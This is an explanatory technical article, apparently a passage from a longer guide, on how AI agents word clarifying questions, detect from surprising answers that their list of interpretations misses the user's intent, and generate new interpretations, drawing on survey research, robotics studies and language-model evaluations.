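Some tools add an "Other" option automatically. According to LangChain's *ASK_USER_TOOL_DESCRIPTION*, the instructions a model reads before using a question tool, "Other" is always available on multiple-choice questions, and users who may select several answers can type more than one of their own. The model can also ask a question with no listed answers. OpenClaw, an agent that people can use through chat apps such as Telegram and Slack, adds a free-text "Other" to ordinary decision questions and forbids the model from writing one itself. Users can reply with a number, an option's label or their own words.

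If the software adds the "Other" option, the model can't omit it or show it twice. But if the agent scores its questions, the calculation has to include "Other" as a possible answer, even though the model didn't write it. Otherwise, the agent will score each question as if its own options covered every possible answer.

Subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a job, can't use the question tool in OpenClaw or in Anthropic's kit. A subagent that receives "clean up the reports folder" with a list of four interpretations can't offer the user a fifth, so the main agent should resolve the ambiguity before delegating the task.

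### Wording the option

The "none of these" option should be as visible as the others and should prompt the user to say what they meant. "Something else (say what)" is better than "None of the above", which lets the user reject the list without explaining. The question should not imply that the list is complete, so it could be worded "Which of these, if any, did you mean?"

A bare "something else" may still have little effect. Kalton and Schuman report that adding a token alternative such as "or oppose" to an opinion question usually makes little difference, while spelling out a specific alternative often makes a large one. A developer could therefore add a broad hint suited to the type of task. Most requests about files concern where the files are, what they are called, whether to keep them or what they contain, so the option might read "Something else, such as a change to what's inside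 the files". The agent can offer this hint even if it hasn't thought of correcting the formatting.

"I'm not sure" and "you decide" each need to be a choice separate from "something else". Otherwise undecided users will pick "something else" too, and the agent will look for a missing intent that doesn't exist. If users can choose several answers, someone who wants the files renamed and the formatting corrected can choose renaming and type the rest. "Something else" can go at the end, since Kalton and Schuman found that the order of answers had small effects, around two percentage points in one set of experiments.

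### Reading the answer

When the user types an explanation, the agent should treat it as new evidence about the intent and not match it to the nearest listed interpretation. For example, if renaming was on the list, the agent could easily read "Make the reports consistent" as a request to rename, which would undo the benefit of having asked.

When a user picks a listed answer, the agent should check it before doing anything that is hard to undo. NORC's *Methodological Report 51* describes a survey technique for this called the random probe. Interviewers ask a random subsample of people to explain the listed answer they just chose, which shows whether they understood the question as intended. An agent can do the same by asking, "What's wrong with the current names?" The user who settled for renaming would probably reply that the names are fine and the layout is the problem.

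Asking "So you'd like the files renamed?" is a weaker check, because some people tend to agree with whatever they hear. Kalton and Schuman report an experiment with two opposite statements about whether individuals or social conditions are more to blame for crime. 59.6% of people agreed with the first statement, but only 43.2% disagreed with the second. The two figures would have been equal if the wording had no effect. It's better to describe the consequences, as in "I'll change the file names and leave the contents as they are," because this gives the user something specific to object to.

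Sometimes the user chooses "Other" and types nothing. Even if that raises the catch-all's probability to 1, the agent doesn't know whether to correct the formatting, archive the folder or convert every report to another file type. The user may also have chosen "Other" to dismiss the question. The agent should leave the files alone and ask the user to describe the finished folder in a sentence.

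## Recognising from the answers that the list is wrong

The agent predicts how likely each answer is before it asks a question, so it can check its list by measuring how surprising the actual answers are. The surprise of an answer, in bits, is −log2 of its predicted probability, so an answer with a probability of 0.5 has 1 bit of surprise and one with a probability of 0.05 has 4.3 bits. Surprises add up over a conversation, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities.

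### Surprise in the reports folder conversation

In this example, the agent has four interpretations, allows for 5% of answers being slips, and has no catch-all. The user wants the formatting corrected and truthfully answers "no" three times. "Expected surprise" is the entropy of the predicted answer, which is the average surprise the agent should see if its list is right.

| Question | Probability of "no" | Surprise | Expected surprise | Probability of all answers so far |
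|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing files | 0.50 | 1.0 bits | 1.0 bits | 0.50 |
| Moving files | 0.52 | 0.9 bits | 1.0 bits | 0.26 |
| Renaming files | 0.17 | 2.5 bits | 0.7 bits | 0.045 |

After two answers the agent is already wrong, because it gives renaming a probability of 0.86. But the two "no" answers together had a probability of 0.26, about the same as two heads in a row, so they don't look odd. The third answer had a one-in-six chance, which is unusual but hardly alarming.

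An alarm set for any answer with a probability below 5%, a common threshold in statistics, would miss this failure. With 5% slips it could never go off, because a "no" has a probability of either 0.95 or 0.05 under every interpretation, and the agent's prediction is an average of those figures, so it can't fall below 0.05.

The same threshold applied to the whole sequence detects the failure, but only narrowly, because the sequence has a probability of 0.045. The result also depends on the assumed slip rate. The probability is 0.01 with 1% slips, but 0.081 with 10% slips, which is too high to trigger the alarm.

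A fixed threshold on the sequence's probability is also unreliable for long conversations, which are always improbable. "Do you open this folder often?" halves the probability whatever the user says, so five questions like it reduce it to 0.03 even if the list is perfect. Comparing total surprise with expected surprise removes this effect. Here the total is 4.5 bits against an expected 2.7, and the third answer accounts for all of the excess.

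To judge whether an excess is too large, the agent can simulate users with intents drawn from its list and see how often their answers are at least as improbable as the real ones. Three yes/no questions allow only eight possible sequences, so this frequency is easy to calculate exactly. Users with a listed intent give three "no" answers, or something less likely, 14% of the time, so an alarm that wrongly goes off for only 5% of such users would not go off here. The 14% is very nearly the chance that someone slips at least once in three answers, because any single slip produces a sequence that none of the four interpretations predicts.

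A simpler test follows from this. The agent counts the fewest slips that any listed interpretation needs to explain the answers, then works out how often a user would slip that many times or more. For the agent that keeps asking its three questions in turn:

| "No" answers so far | Fewest slips needed | Chance of that many or more |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 14% |
| 6 | 2 | 3.3% |
| 9 | 3 | 0.8% |

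With a 5% limit, the alarm goes off at the sixth answer, but an agent that acts at a probability of 0.8 would have renamed the files after the second.

### Three users who give the same answers

The table assumes that slips are independent, so that a user who misspeaks once will probably answer correctly next time. People who misunderstand a question tend to misunderstand it again. Three quite different users could say "no" to removing, moving and renaming files:

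| User | What they want | Why they said "no" three times |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | Rename the files | Slipped on the third answer |
| Literal | Delete duplicates | Thinks of deleting spare copies as keeping every report |
| Missing intent | Correct the formatting | Answered truthfully |

Surprise is the same for all three, so the agent can infer from it that something is wrong but not what. The agent can separate them by rewording its questions. The careless user should answer "yes" to "Would you like different file names?", and the literal user should answer "yes" to "Shall I delete the spare copies?" Someone who wants the formatting corrected will say "no" to both. Repeating the original questions would separate only the careless user from the others.

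An agent that distrusts a good list because the user slipped once drops the right interpretation and makes the user explain everything again. If it instead dismisses a real misfit as noise, it carries on and renames the files based on a wrong interpretation. Designers can easily cause this second error by accident if they let the agent adjust its estimate of how often each user answers wrongly. The estimate that best fits three "no" answers is one in three, and at that rate the answers are unsurprising, so the agent has no reason to doubt the list.

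Which error is more likely depends on how often the list is incomplete. This example ignores literal users and assumes that everyone with an unlisted intent says "no" to all three questions. If one user in five has an unlisted intent, 85% of the people who say "no" three times have one. If one user in fifty does, the share falls to 31%, and most people who say "no" three times are careless users whose intent was on the list.

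### Estimating the person's reliability along with their intent

Researchers in robotics have found a way to use an apparently unreliable person as a warning about the list. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, consider a robot arm that learns what a person wants by watching how they move it. Standard methods work out which hypothesis is most probable. Bobu and colleagues also ask whether any hypothesis explains the person's behaviour well. Their method works like this:

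1. The robot lists possible objectives. In their experiments these are 19 ways of weighting three concerns: moving efficiently, keeping the cup near the table and keeping it away from a laptop.
2. It gives each movement a cost under each objective, and assumes that people tend to choose cheap movements. A number called β sets how strong this tendency is. The probability of a movement is e^(−β × cost), divided by the sum of the same expression over the alternative movements.
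3. It applies Bayes' rule to every combination of objective and β, with nine values of β from 0.01 to 100.
4. If the most probable β is below a threshold under every objective, the robot raises a flag.

When β is zero, every movement is equally likely, so the person seems to act at random. When β is very large, the person always picks the movement with the lowest penalty. For a yes/no answer, β serves the same purpose as the slip rate. If the penalty for the wrong answer is 1 higher than for the right one, the person slips 50% of the time at β = 0 and 5% of the time at β = 2.9.

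The method also works for the reports folder with just two levels of reliability, equally likely at the start. One is the usual 5% slip rate, and the other is 50%, which means that the answers are unrelated to the interpretation. Two "no" answers fit renaming well, and if renaming is right there is a 78% chance that the user is reliable. After the third answer, each interpretation is consistent with the answers only if one of the three was a slip. Under each interpretation there is a 73% chance that the answers are unrelated to it, so the agent raises the flag.

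It would do the same for the careless user who wants the files renamed. That user's next two answers fit renaming, which brings the chance that they are reliable back up to 57% and clears the flag. The user who wants the formatting corrected also clears it at the fifth answer, because again saying "no" to removing and moving files fits renaming just as well. Their next "no", to renaming, raises the flag again, and it stays up however often the agent repeats the three questions. The rule raises its first alarm sooner than counting slips, which took six answers, but it also raises more false alarms.

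Bobu and colleagues tested their method on 12 people, who each guided a robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, across a laptop. The robot did its calculations afterwards:

| What people tried to do | On the robot's list? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | 10 of 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right objective |
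| Keep the cup away from their own body | No | Low confidence in every objective |
| The same, from a different starting position | No | Some demonstrations gave high confidence in avoiding the laptop |
| Keep the cup near the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all 12 together |

In the third case, the robot makes a mistake like the agent's mistake about renaming. Some people who kept the cup away from their body also happened to keep it away from the laptop, so a listed objective explained their movements. Combining all 12 demonstrations lowered the robot's confidence, because other people had ignored the laptop. In the fourth case, the objective was on the list but the robot's model of people was wrong. It expected them to lower the cup to the table at once, but most lowered it gradually.

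*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) had already applied the idea to a person who pushes the robot while it works. The robot has to respond almost immediately, so it approximates β by comparing the force of the push with the smallest force that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. Someone who wants the cup nearer the table should push straight down. If they push mostly sideways, they are probably trying to change something else, so β is low and the robot learns little from the push.

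When 12 people each gave the robot single pushes, β was significantly higher if the robot's model included what the person was correcting (p = 0.0017). Another 12 people then taught a robot that learned as it worked. The new method was compared with one that learned equally from every push, using regret, the gap between the path the robot took and the one the person wanted. The new method ended with significantly less regret when the robot's model didn't include what the person was correcting (p = 0.001), but the two methods did equally well when it did.

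The participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of how well the robot completed the task and understood them did not differ significantly. This is to be expected, since the robot stops learning the wrong thing but still can't learn the right one. The study had only 12 participants, 10 of them with technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which goal to teach. Users with their own goals may push the robot less consistently.

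### How a long list hides the problem

Bobu and colleagues say the most important limitation of their work is that a robot can mistake a missing objective for slight noise, particularly when it has a rich set of hypotheses, because one of them is then more likely to explain any single piece of evidence. They conclude that the robot needs a lot of varied input, so that eventually no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it.

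A longer list of interpretations is worth having because it is more likely to include the user's real intent, but it makes a bad fit harder to see when that intent is missing. Suppose the agent's list in the reports folder example also includes "convert every report to PDF", so each of the five interpretations starts at a probability of 0.2. Someone who wants PDFs would say "no" to removing, moving and renaming files. The three "no" answers now have a joint probability of 0.21 instead of 0.045, none of the tests above flags a problem, and the agent gives converting to PDF a probability of 0.83.

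A language model can always write another interpretation that fits the answers so far, so an agent can rarely rely on a few yes/no answers to reveal that the user's intent is missing from its list. It needs to ask questions on different subjects. For example, if the user answers that a file's contents should change, that rules out both renaming the file and converting it to PDF.

The researchers also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing hypothesis from a wrong model of how people behave, which is the problem of the literal user again. In more recent work from the same line of research, *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study a different fault, in which a robot knows about a feature of the task but has learned little about it because the person wasn't paying attention to it while teaching. Their robot identifies these features, asks the person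 to compare movements that differ in them and says which features to focus on. In simulation, starting from this diagnosis did up to 30.8% better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. But the robot chooses from candidate features that someone has supplied, so it can't discover that one is missing.

### What people say besides yes and no

Yes/no answers carry little information, and users usually have more to say. Linguists who study conversation have described how people catch misunderstandings through third-position repair. One person says something, the other's reply reveals how they understood it, and the first person can correct them in the third turn (*Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue*, 2026).

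An agent's clarifying question takes the second turn in this pattern. "Should any files be removed?" reveals that the agent is thinking about whole files, and the user's reply is the chance to put that right. A pair of buttons marked "yes" and "no" takes that chance away. In a free-text reply, the agent can look for these signs:

- **A rejected premise.** Asked whether to sort the files or rename them, the user replies, "Neither, they're fine where they are." A plain "no" would look like an ordinary answer.
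- **"Either is fine" to a question that should have been decisive.** Someone who wants the files sorted would not be happy to have them renamed. If the agent expected this reply from only 5% of people with a listed intent, it carries 4.3 bits of surprise. It may also come from a user who hasn't decided.
- **A new noun or goal.** "No, but the headings are all over the place" mentions something that appears in none of the interpretations.
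- **Repeated corrections or a repeated request.** A user who says, "I just want the reports to look tidy," after two questions is telling the agent that neither question was relevant.

The agent can include such remarks in its user model. As an illustration, suppose it expects 2% of users with a listed intent to bring up an unlisted subject, and 30% of users whose intent is unlisted. If the catch-all starts at a probability of 0.2, a single remark about headings raises it to 0.79. Three plain "no" answers raised it to only 0.41 when the agent treated "yes" and "no" as equally likely under the catch-all.

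An answer of "no preference" is especially suspect when the agent's question rested on a false assumption. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a question-asking model that had learned to open with "You mentioned", followed by a preference the user had never mentioned. The simulated user did not correct it and gave replies such as "I don't have a strong preference about that", so training did not expose the fault. Four of the five questions got uninformative answers, and the model never found out what the user preferred.

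### How well language models notice

Few studies have measured whether language models recognise that a user's intent is missing from a list of interpretations. Several others have tested related skills, with mixed results.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, could find messages in which users commented on the previous answer, for example by rephrasing a request or pointing out a mistake. On short excerpts that always ended in such a message, it found 69% of them. On entire conversations it found only 36%, and 39% of the messages it flagged were not feedback. More than half of users' later messages in these conversations contained feedback, mostly requests to improve answers that were on the right subject. Feedback alone is therefore too common to be a useful sign that the agent's list of interpretations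 is wrong.

A newer model did much better with a second check. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 real sessions between programmers and coding agents for points where the programmer pushed back. The first pass produced 29,896 records. A second pass checked whether the conversation supported each one and kept 53.9% of them. Human experts reviewed 200 of the remaining records and judged 93% genuine. In one common type of false alarm, the model flagged behaviour as wrong although the programmer had not objected.

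The agent had misread the programmer's intent in 27% of the remaining 16,118 episodes. In 44% of those cases, the programmer had left an important gap in the request and the agent had filled it plausibly but wrongly, for instance by building an endlessly scrolling page instead of one with numbered pages. Of the few episodes that ended in a visible resolution, 91% needed an explicit correction from the programmer. The researchers examined finished sessions, so the model had information about how they turned out that an agent in the middle of a conversation lacks.

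Noticing an explicit change of subject is easier, but models have failed at that too. In Rana, Man and colleagues' *AgentChangeBench* (2025), simulated customers of a bank, a shop and an airline switched to a new goal partway through the conversation, often saying so. On new airline tasks, GPT-4o acknowledged the new goal without passing the customer to a human 92% of the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 79% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 49%. Developers have since replaced all three models, so the figures are more useful for showing that the skill varies than for judging current agents.

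Tools that detect a breakdown in a conversation address a different problem. *ChatChecker* (2025) uses a scale from "easy to continue" to "difficult to continue at all". The conversation about the reports folder would count as easy to continue until the agent renamed the files. *Detect, Explain, Escalate* (2025) does offer a useful design, in which a small, inexpensive model watches every turn and calls a larger one only when necessary. An agent could use the same design to look for missing intents.

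Asking the model to review its own list is a poor substitute for reading the user's reply. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, planted errors in answers and had models repair them with and without a simulated user's comment. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% of the errors without the comment and 96% with it, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 43% to 78%. For the cases that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only with the comment, a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions without seeing the comment and preferred the corrected one only 55% of the time. On complaints from real conversations the figure was 34%, although human reviewers agreed only weakly with the automatic check of whether those complaints had been resolved. A model that has overlooked the formatting may likewise fail to detect that its list leaves it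 out.

These results suggest checking each free-text reply in two passes before turning it into a "yes" or a "no". In the first pass, the model quotes any words in the reply that none of the listed interpretations explains. In the second, it sees only the quotation, the question and the list, and judges whether the words point to an interpretation that isn't listed. For "No, but the headings are all over the place", the agent would quote "the headings", find nothing on its list that involves them, and start looking for new interpretations before recording the "no" as evidence for renaming.

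## Generating new interpretations after a surprising answer

When the agent suspects that its list lacks the user's intent, it can ask the language model for more interpretations, which is called regeneration. This time the model also has the conversation so far. The agent learns little about what the user wants from three "no" answers, but they rule out much of what the model would otherwise suggest.

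### Why copying old guesses can't help

Developers often call this step resampling, but the word already has another meaning in statistics. A particle filter is a program that tracks something uncertain, such as a robot's position, by keeping many guesses, or particles. It weights each guess by how well it predicted the latest observation. When a few guesses hold most of the weight, the program resamples by drawing a new collection at random from the old one, favoring guesses with more weight. Heavy guesses get several copies, and light ones tend to disappear.

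Suppose the agent kept 20 particles, five for each interpretation of "clean up the reports folder". After two "no" answers, each with a 5% chance of being a slip, renaming has a probability of 0.86, so about 17 of the 20 new particles would be copies of "rename files to one scheme". None could be about formatting, because none of the original particles was. Resampling can also lose an interpretation that was on the list. Sorting has a probability of 0.045, so there is a 39% chance that 20 draws miss it, and later resampling can't bring it back.

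Particle filters for numerical quantities often shift each copied guess slightly, which helps if a robot's true position is a few centimetres from the nearest guess. But a slight change to the interpretation "rename files to one scheme" just gives a different naming scheme. Only a source of new ideas, such as the language model, can supply the missing interpretation. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their interpretations "particles", but their agent has the model propose a new set each turn, which may keep or drop old ones.

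### How BED-LLM rebuilds its list

A regeneration step has five parts:

1. Put the request and every question and answer in the prompt, using the user's own words where there are any.
2. Ask for a varied batch of interpretations in one reply.
3. Discard those that contradict earlier answers.
4. Keep the old interpretations that still fit, and merge any that mean the same thing.
5. Set new weights.

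Choudhury and colleagues, who tested their version on 20 Questions, describe it in the most detail. Their prompt lists the most recent answer first so that the model gives it priority. They instruct the model to generate candidates that satisfy every clue, look for features that the clues leave open, and vary the candidates on those features.

A language model then estimates, for each candidate and each earlier question, how likely the received answer would have been if that candidate were right. The agent discards any candidate with an estimate below 0.2. For candidates from the previous turn, the model checks only the newest answer, which saves time. If fewer than 15 candidates remain, the agent repeats the cycle up to three times, with the earlier candidates in the prompt so that the model doesn't generate them again. All remaining candidates get equal weight.

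When only one candidate remains, the agent asks "Is it this?" instead of assuming so. A "no" uses up one of the 20 questions and goes into the history, where it rules that candidate out.

With a cut-off of 0.2, one unlikely answer is enough to discard an interpretation. At a 5% slip rate, each of the agent's four interpretations gave one of the three "no" answers a probability of 0.05, so this check would discard all four, including renaming, which the careless user who slipped once wanted. The agent in the reports folder example instead keeps old interpretations and uses Bayes' rule to lower their weights.

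### What the consistency check was worth

Choudhury and colleagues ran the game on three sets of 100 targets: animals, celebrities, and things of any kind. They told the agent only the name of the category. Before the first answer, the agent's list has about 15 candidates and can't depend on the target, so on average the target can be on it in at most about 15 of the 100 games. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, found 93 of the animals, so in most of those games it must have added the right animal to its list later.

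To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed or replaced them one at a time. These are GPT-4o's success rates:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Without the consistency filtering | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| With filtering, but choosing the question that splits the list most evenly | 83% | 63% | 40% |
| No list, the model simply asks a question | 45% | 45% | 34% |

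Without filtering, the success rate fell by 15 to 70 percentage points for all six models on all three sets. On animals and things, GPT-4o did worse with an unchecked list than with no list. An agent that scores questions against a list full of candidates the user has already ruled out will ask questions that separate those candidates. For the reports folder, the model might suggest "delete last year's reports" after the user has refused any deletion, and the agent would then ask about deletion again.

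The even-split method (third row) uses a cruder score that treats all answers as certain. With a filtered list, it still beat the full score with an unfiltered list by 58 points on animals. For these tasks, a consistent list helped more than a better way of scoring questions.

Some of the loss may have causes other than the missing check. The weakened version replaced the whole step that builds the list with the model's raw suggestions, so it may also have lost the varied batches and the equal weights.

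The results also provide little evidence about cases where the user's intent is missing from the generated interpretations. The "misspecification" tests changed only the answering model, so the questioner could still generate the target. Every target was also a named thing that a language model had probably seen often in training, whereas a person's wish for a particular kind of tidiness has no standard name.

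Choudhury and colleagues' second test is somewhat closer to that. The agent could ask five multiple-choice questions to learn a simulated person's taste in films, and each interpretation was a paragraph describing that taste. The method still did better than simply prompting the model, but by less than in the guessing game. The fifth choice in every question was "none of the above". With a consistency check, that answer immediately counts against every interpretation that predicted one of the other four choices.

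### Earlier results with and without a given list

Hu and colleagues had already measured in 2024 how much an agent loses when it has to write its own list, by comparing the closed and open settings described earlier. In the open setting, the model's list had five or ten items, and the model refreshed it every round. For 20 Questions, it spent the first three rounds asking questions without a list, because the researchers thought an early list could misdirect it. They don't describe a separate check on the refreshed items. These are the success rates for GPT-4:

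| Task | Plain prompting, no list given | Their method, own list | Their method, list given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Questions, common items | 48.6% | 55.3% | 71.2% |
| 20 Questions, wider set of things | 16.5% | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Diagnosis, 5 diseases | 44.2% | 49.1% | 97.0% |
| Diagnosis, larger set | 45.7% | 67.4% | 88.0% |
| Car and laptop faults | 38.4% | 43.5% | 67.3% |

The method of choosing questions helped on every task, even with a list the model wrote itself. But on the five-disease test, the method added only 5 points with the model's own list, and switching to the correct list added another 48. Plain prompting with the correct list reached 91.3% on that test.

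The gap between the last two columns comes only partly from answers the model failed to think of, because a list of five diseases also rules out everything else and fixes the name of each one. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these figures mainly show how much a complete list can help, not how large the gap would be today.

### Giving a late interpretation a probability

If the agent generates new interpretations after the third "no" and the model suggests "correct the formatting inside the reports", Bayes' rule cannot give that interpretation a probability above zero, because it wasn't on the list and so started at zero.

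Wenmackers and Romeijn propose a second rule for this situation. The new hypothesis takes its starting probability from the catch-all, a step that the philosopher John Earman called "shaving off". The agent then treats the hypothesis as if it had been on the list from the beginning and updates it on all the evidence so far. The probabilities of the old hypotheses keep the same ratios to one another.

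For the reports folder, the catch-all began at 0.2. Let the new interpretation take half of that, which leaves 0.1 for intents that nobody has listed yet. With 5% slips and equal chances of "yes" and "no" under the catch-all, the calculation is:

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Probability of three "no" answers | After updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four old interpretations | 0.2 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 | 0.07 |
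| Correct the formatting | 0.1 | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.857 | 0.64 |
| Something else | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.09 |

The formatting interpretation goes straight to 0.64, although it started with half the weight of the others. "Should anything inside the files change?" scored zero when the agent had only its four interpretations, but it now scores 0.57 bits, compared with 0.39 for the best of the three old questions. The agent now has a reason to ask this question, which would have exposed its mistake.

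Wenmackers and Romeijn give the catch-all no definite starting probability. In *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) reply that this leaves it unclear how much an agent can take from the catch-all for new hypotheses. A definite figure such as 0.2 sets a limit. Earman worried that later theories would get smaller and smaller shares. If each regeneration takes half of what is left of that 0.2, the second batch starts with 0.05 and the third with 0.025. An agent can tolerate this because it shouldn't need many batches before it tries something else.

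### An interpretation made to fit the answers

The 0.64 is less impressive than it looks because any new interpretation was bound to agree with the three "no" answers. The model had read those answers and been instructed to fit them before it wrote the interpretation, and the consistency check would have discarded any suggestion that didn't fit. If the model had suggested only "translate the reports into French", that would also have reached 0.64.

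Critics call this double counting, because the agent uses the same answers to invent the interpretation and then to confirm it. Sterkenburg and de Heide show how strong the effect can be. If a coin lands heads nine times out of ten, even the correct hypothesis gives a typical sequence of ten tosses a probability of only about 4%. Someone who has seen the tosses can propose a hypothesis that gives that exact sequence a probability of 100%. If this new hypothesis starts with a probability of just over 1 in 200, the tosses raise it above 1 in 10.

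Wenmackers and Romeijn defend the use of old evidence with their example of a food inspector who came to suspect that her test strips were contaminated. Suppose contaminated strips always turn positive, and she gives this suspicion a probability of 1%, as if she had thought of it before testing, and splits the rest evenly between the two kinds of kitchen. Her five positive results then raise the 1% to 98%. Wenmackers and Romeijn think it reasonable for her to stop ordering dishes at that point, and few people would disagree.

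The two sides differ less than it seems, because the order in which the agent has its ideas doesn't matter in itself. If records showed that one in ten people who ask for a folder clean-up want the formatting corrected, 0.1 would be the right starting probability for that interpretation, and the three answers would be evidence for it. The mistake is to give a starting probability of 0.1 to whichever interpretation the model has produced to match the answers. The inspector could justify her 1% because strips do get contaminated, but there is no comparable reason to give French 0.1.

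Asking for several new interpretations reduces the problem. If five pass the check and share the 0.1 equally, each ends up with a probability of about 0.13, and the agent has to ask more questions to tell them apart. A single suggestion may reach 0.64 only because the model stopped at its first idea.

Another safeguard is to let old answers count less in favor of the new interpretation. Sterkenburg and de Heide propose treating it as though it had predicted the past evidence exactly as well as the agent did. That evidence then barely raises its probability, so any large increase has to come from new answers. A simpler compromise gives it half of the catch-all's current probability, which is 0.41 after three "no" answers. The next table compares the three rules. After regenerating, the agent asks "Should anything inside the files change?" and then "Is correcting the formatting what you meant?",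 and the user says "yes" to both.

| Rule for the new interpretation | At once | After the first "yes" | After the second "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at 0.1, full credit for old answers | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Half of the catch-all's current 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.97 |
| Starts at 0.1, almost no credit for old answers | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.93 |

The two rules disagree most before the user has given any fresh answers, when an agent might already act, and nearly agree after two. With a threshold of 0.8, the first rule would let the agent start editing reports after one fresh answer. The agent can therefore use either rule, as long as it doesn't act on a late interpretation until the user has given at least one answer that the model hadn't seen when it wrote that interpretation.

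### When regeneration fails

The model may offer an old interpretation in new words. Suppose the agent regenerates after the second "no", when renaming has a probability of 0.70, and the model suggests "give the files consistent names". If the agent treats this as new and gives it half of the catch-all's starting probability, the two versions of renaming together reach 0.84. An agent that acts at 0.8 would then rename every file, although regenerating was supposed to prevent this. If the model had suggested correcting the formatting instead, renaming would have fallen to 0.56.

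Choudhury and colleagues remove duplicates, which is easier with animal names than with descriptions of what someone wants. The earlier rule of grouping samples by what the agent would do to the folder works here too, and the agent should apply it before taking anything from the catch-all.

A second failure is harder to see, because the model generates the right interpretation but the check rejects it. The literal user who wants duplicates deleted said "no" to "Should any files be removed?" That answer stays in the history, so the check rejects "delete duplicates" every time the model generates it, and the user's intent never reaches the list. If the check wrongly rejects the right interpretation for one answer in twenty, there is a 40% chance that it does so at least once in ten answers.

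The agent can record each rejected interpretation and the answer that ruled it out. If none remain, it can return to those ruled out by a single answer and ask about that point again in different words. For example, with a user who takes questions literally, it would ask "Shall I delete the spare copies?" before proposing a more unusual interpretation.

To judge an answer, Choudhury and colleagues had the model predict it from the interpretation and the question alone. When they added the conversation so far to that prompt, the agent's success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons, by up to 14 points. They had expected the extra context to distract the model. The conversation therefore belongs in the prompt that generates interpretations, but not in the one that predicts each answer.

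Regeneration may also produce nothing useful, because a model that has just read three questions about whole files may keep suggesting operations on whole files. It may help to ask the model what the rejected interpretations have in common, and then ask for some that lack it. All four rejected interpretations would change which files exist, where they are or what they are called, so the obvious alternative is a change to their contents. No one seems to have tested this prompt, and it can't help with an intent the model would never generate.

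### Every turn or only after an alarm

Hu and colleagues, Choudhury and colleagues, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues all refresh or add to the list of interpretations at every turn. The agent could instead keep its first list and regenerate it only when the user gives a surprising answer or mentions something new.

Refreshing the list of candidates every turn is slower. The full BED-LLM method took about two and a half hours to play the 100 animal games with Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, compared with 26 minutes for simply prompting the model for each question. Most of the extra time went to building lists and scoring questions, not the consistency check. Without that check, the games took over three hours because the agent needed many more questions to finish. A short list can be enough for scoring. In one game examined, scoring with 10 candidates ranked five possible questions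 in the same order as scoring with 85.

Sterkenburg and de Heide raise a deeper objection to constant refreshing. They prove that an agent whose list includes the truth will end up making correct predictions if only finitely many new hypotheses arrive afterwards, but may not if false ones keep arriving forever. In their example, the agent already has the right hypothesis about a coin that lands tails one time in ten, but new hypotheses keep arriving that predict tails on the next toss. The agent gives each of them a little over a tenth of its belief, so its estimate for tails repeatedly exceeds the true figure. A conversation about a folder is far too short for an endless supply of hypotheses, but an agent that admits new interpretations each turn and gives them full credit for fitting old answers has the same weakness.

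Frequent regeneration also hides signs that the real intent is missing from the list, because each new batch fits the answers so far and makes them look less surprising. If each batch takes half of the catch-all's probability, three uneventful turns reduce it from 0.2 to 0.025, although the agent has found no evidence that its list is more complete. An agent that regenerates every turn should therefore calculate surprise from the predictions it made before each answer, and not recalculate it with the new list.

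Waiting for a surprising answer before generating new interpretations avoids these drawbacks but can be too late, because the agent was already leaning towards renaming after two unremarkable answers. If "convert every report to PDF" were on the list, even the third answer would not be surprising.

Sterkenburg and de Heide describe the choice as a tension between keeping inadequate hypotheses and admitting false ones, and leave it unresolved. None of the studies of clarifying agents described here directly compares the two schedules. An agent that can do damage could reasonably generate new interpretations after an alarm and also once before any action that is hard to undo, even if every answer has been as expected. In the reports folder conversation, the second rule would make the agent look for alternatives after two answers, before it renamed anything.

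If no candidate passes the check after regeneration, running the same prompt again probably won't help much, and the agent will have to get the missing idea from the user.

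## Choosing between an open-ended question and a first attempt

When the language model has no useful interpretations left to suggest, the missing idea has to come from the user. The agent can ask an open-ended question, such as "What should be different when I've finished?", or act on its best guess and let the user correct the result. Either way, the user can name an intent that the agent never generated. For example, the user might say "The reports should all have the same layout," which the agent could not have learned by asking about removing, moving or renaming files.

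An open-ended question requires some effort from every user, while a first attempt requires effort only from users whose request the agent misread. However, the attempt may also damage those users' files.

### What the usual score leaves out

To score an open-ended question, the agent simulates the answer that a user with each listed interpretation would give. With the original four interpretations of "clean up the reports folder", the simulated users mention duplicates, old files, folders by year and file names. These answers all differ, so the question scores 2 bits, the most any question could score at this point. But "Which of these four did you mean?" also scores 2 bits, and the user can answer it with one click, so an agent that takes effort into account will choose the list. No simulated user mentions layout, so the open-ended question's score leaves out the answer that would help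 most.

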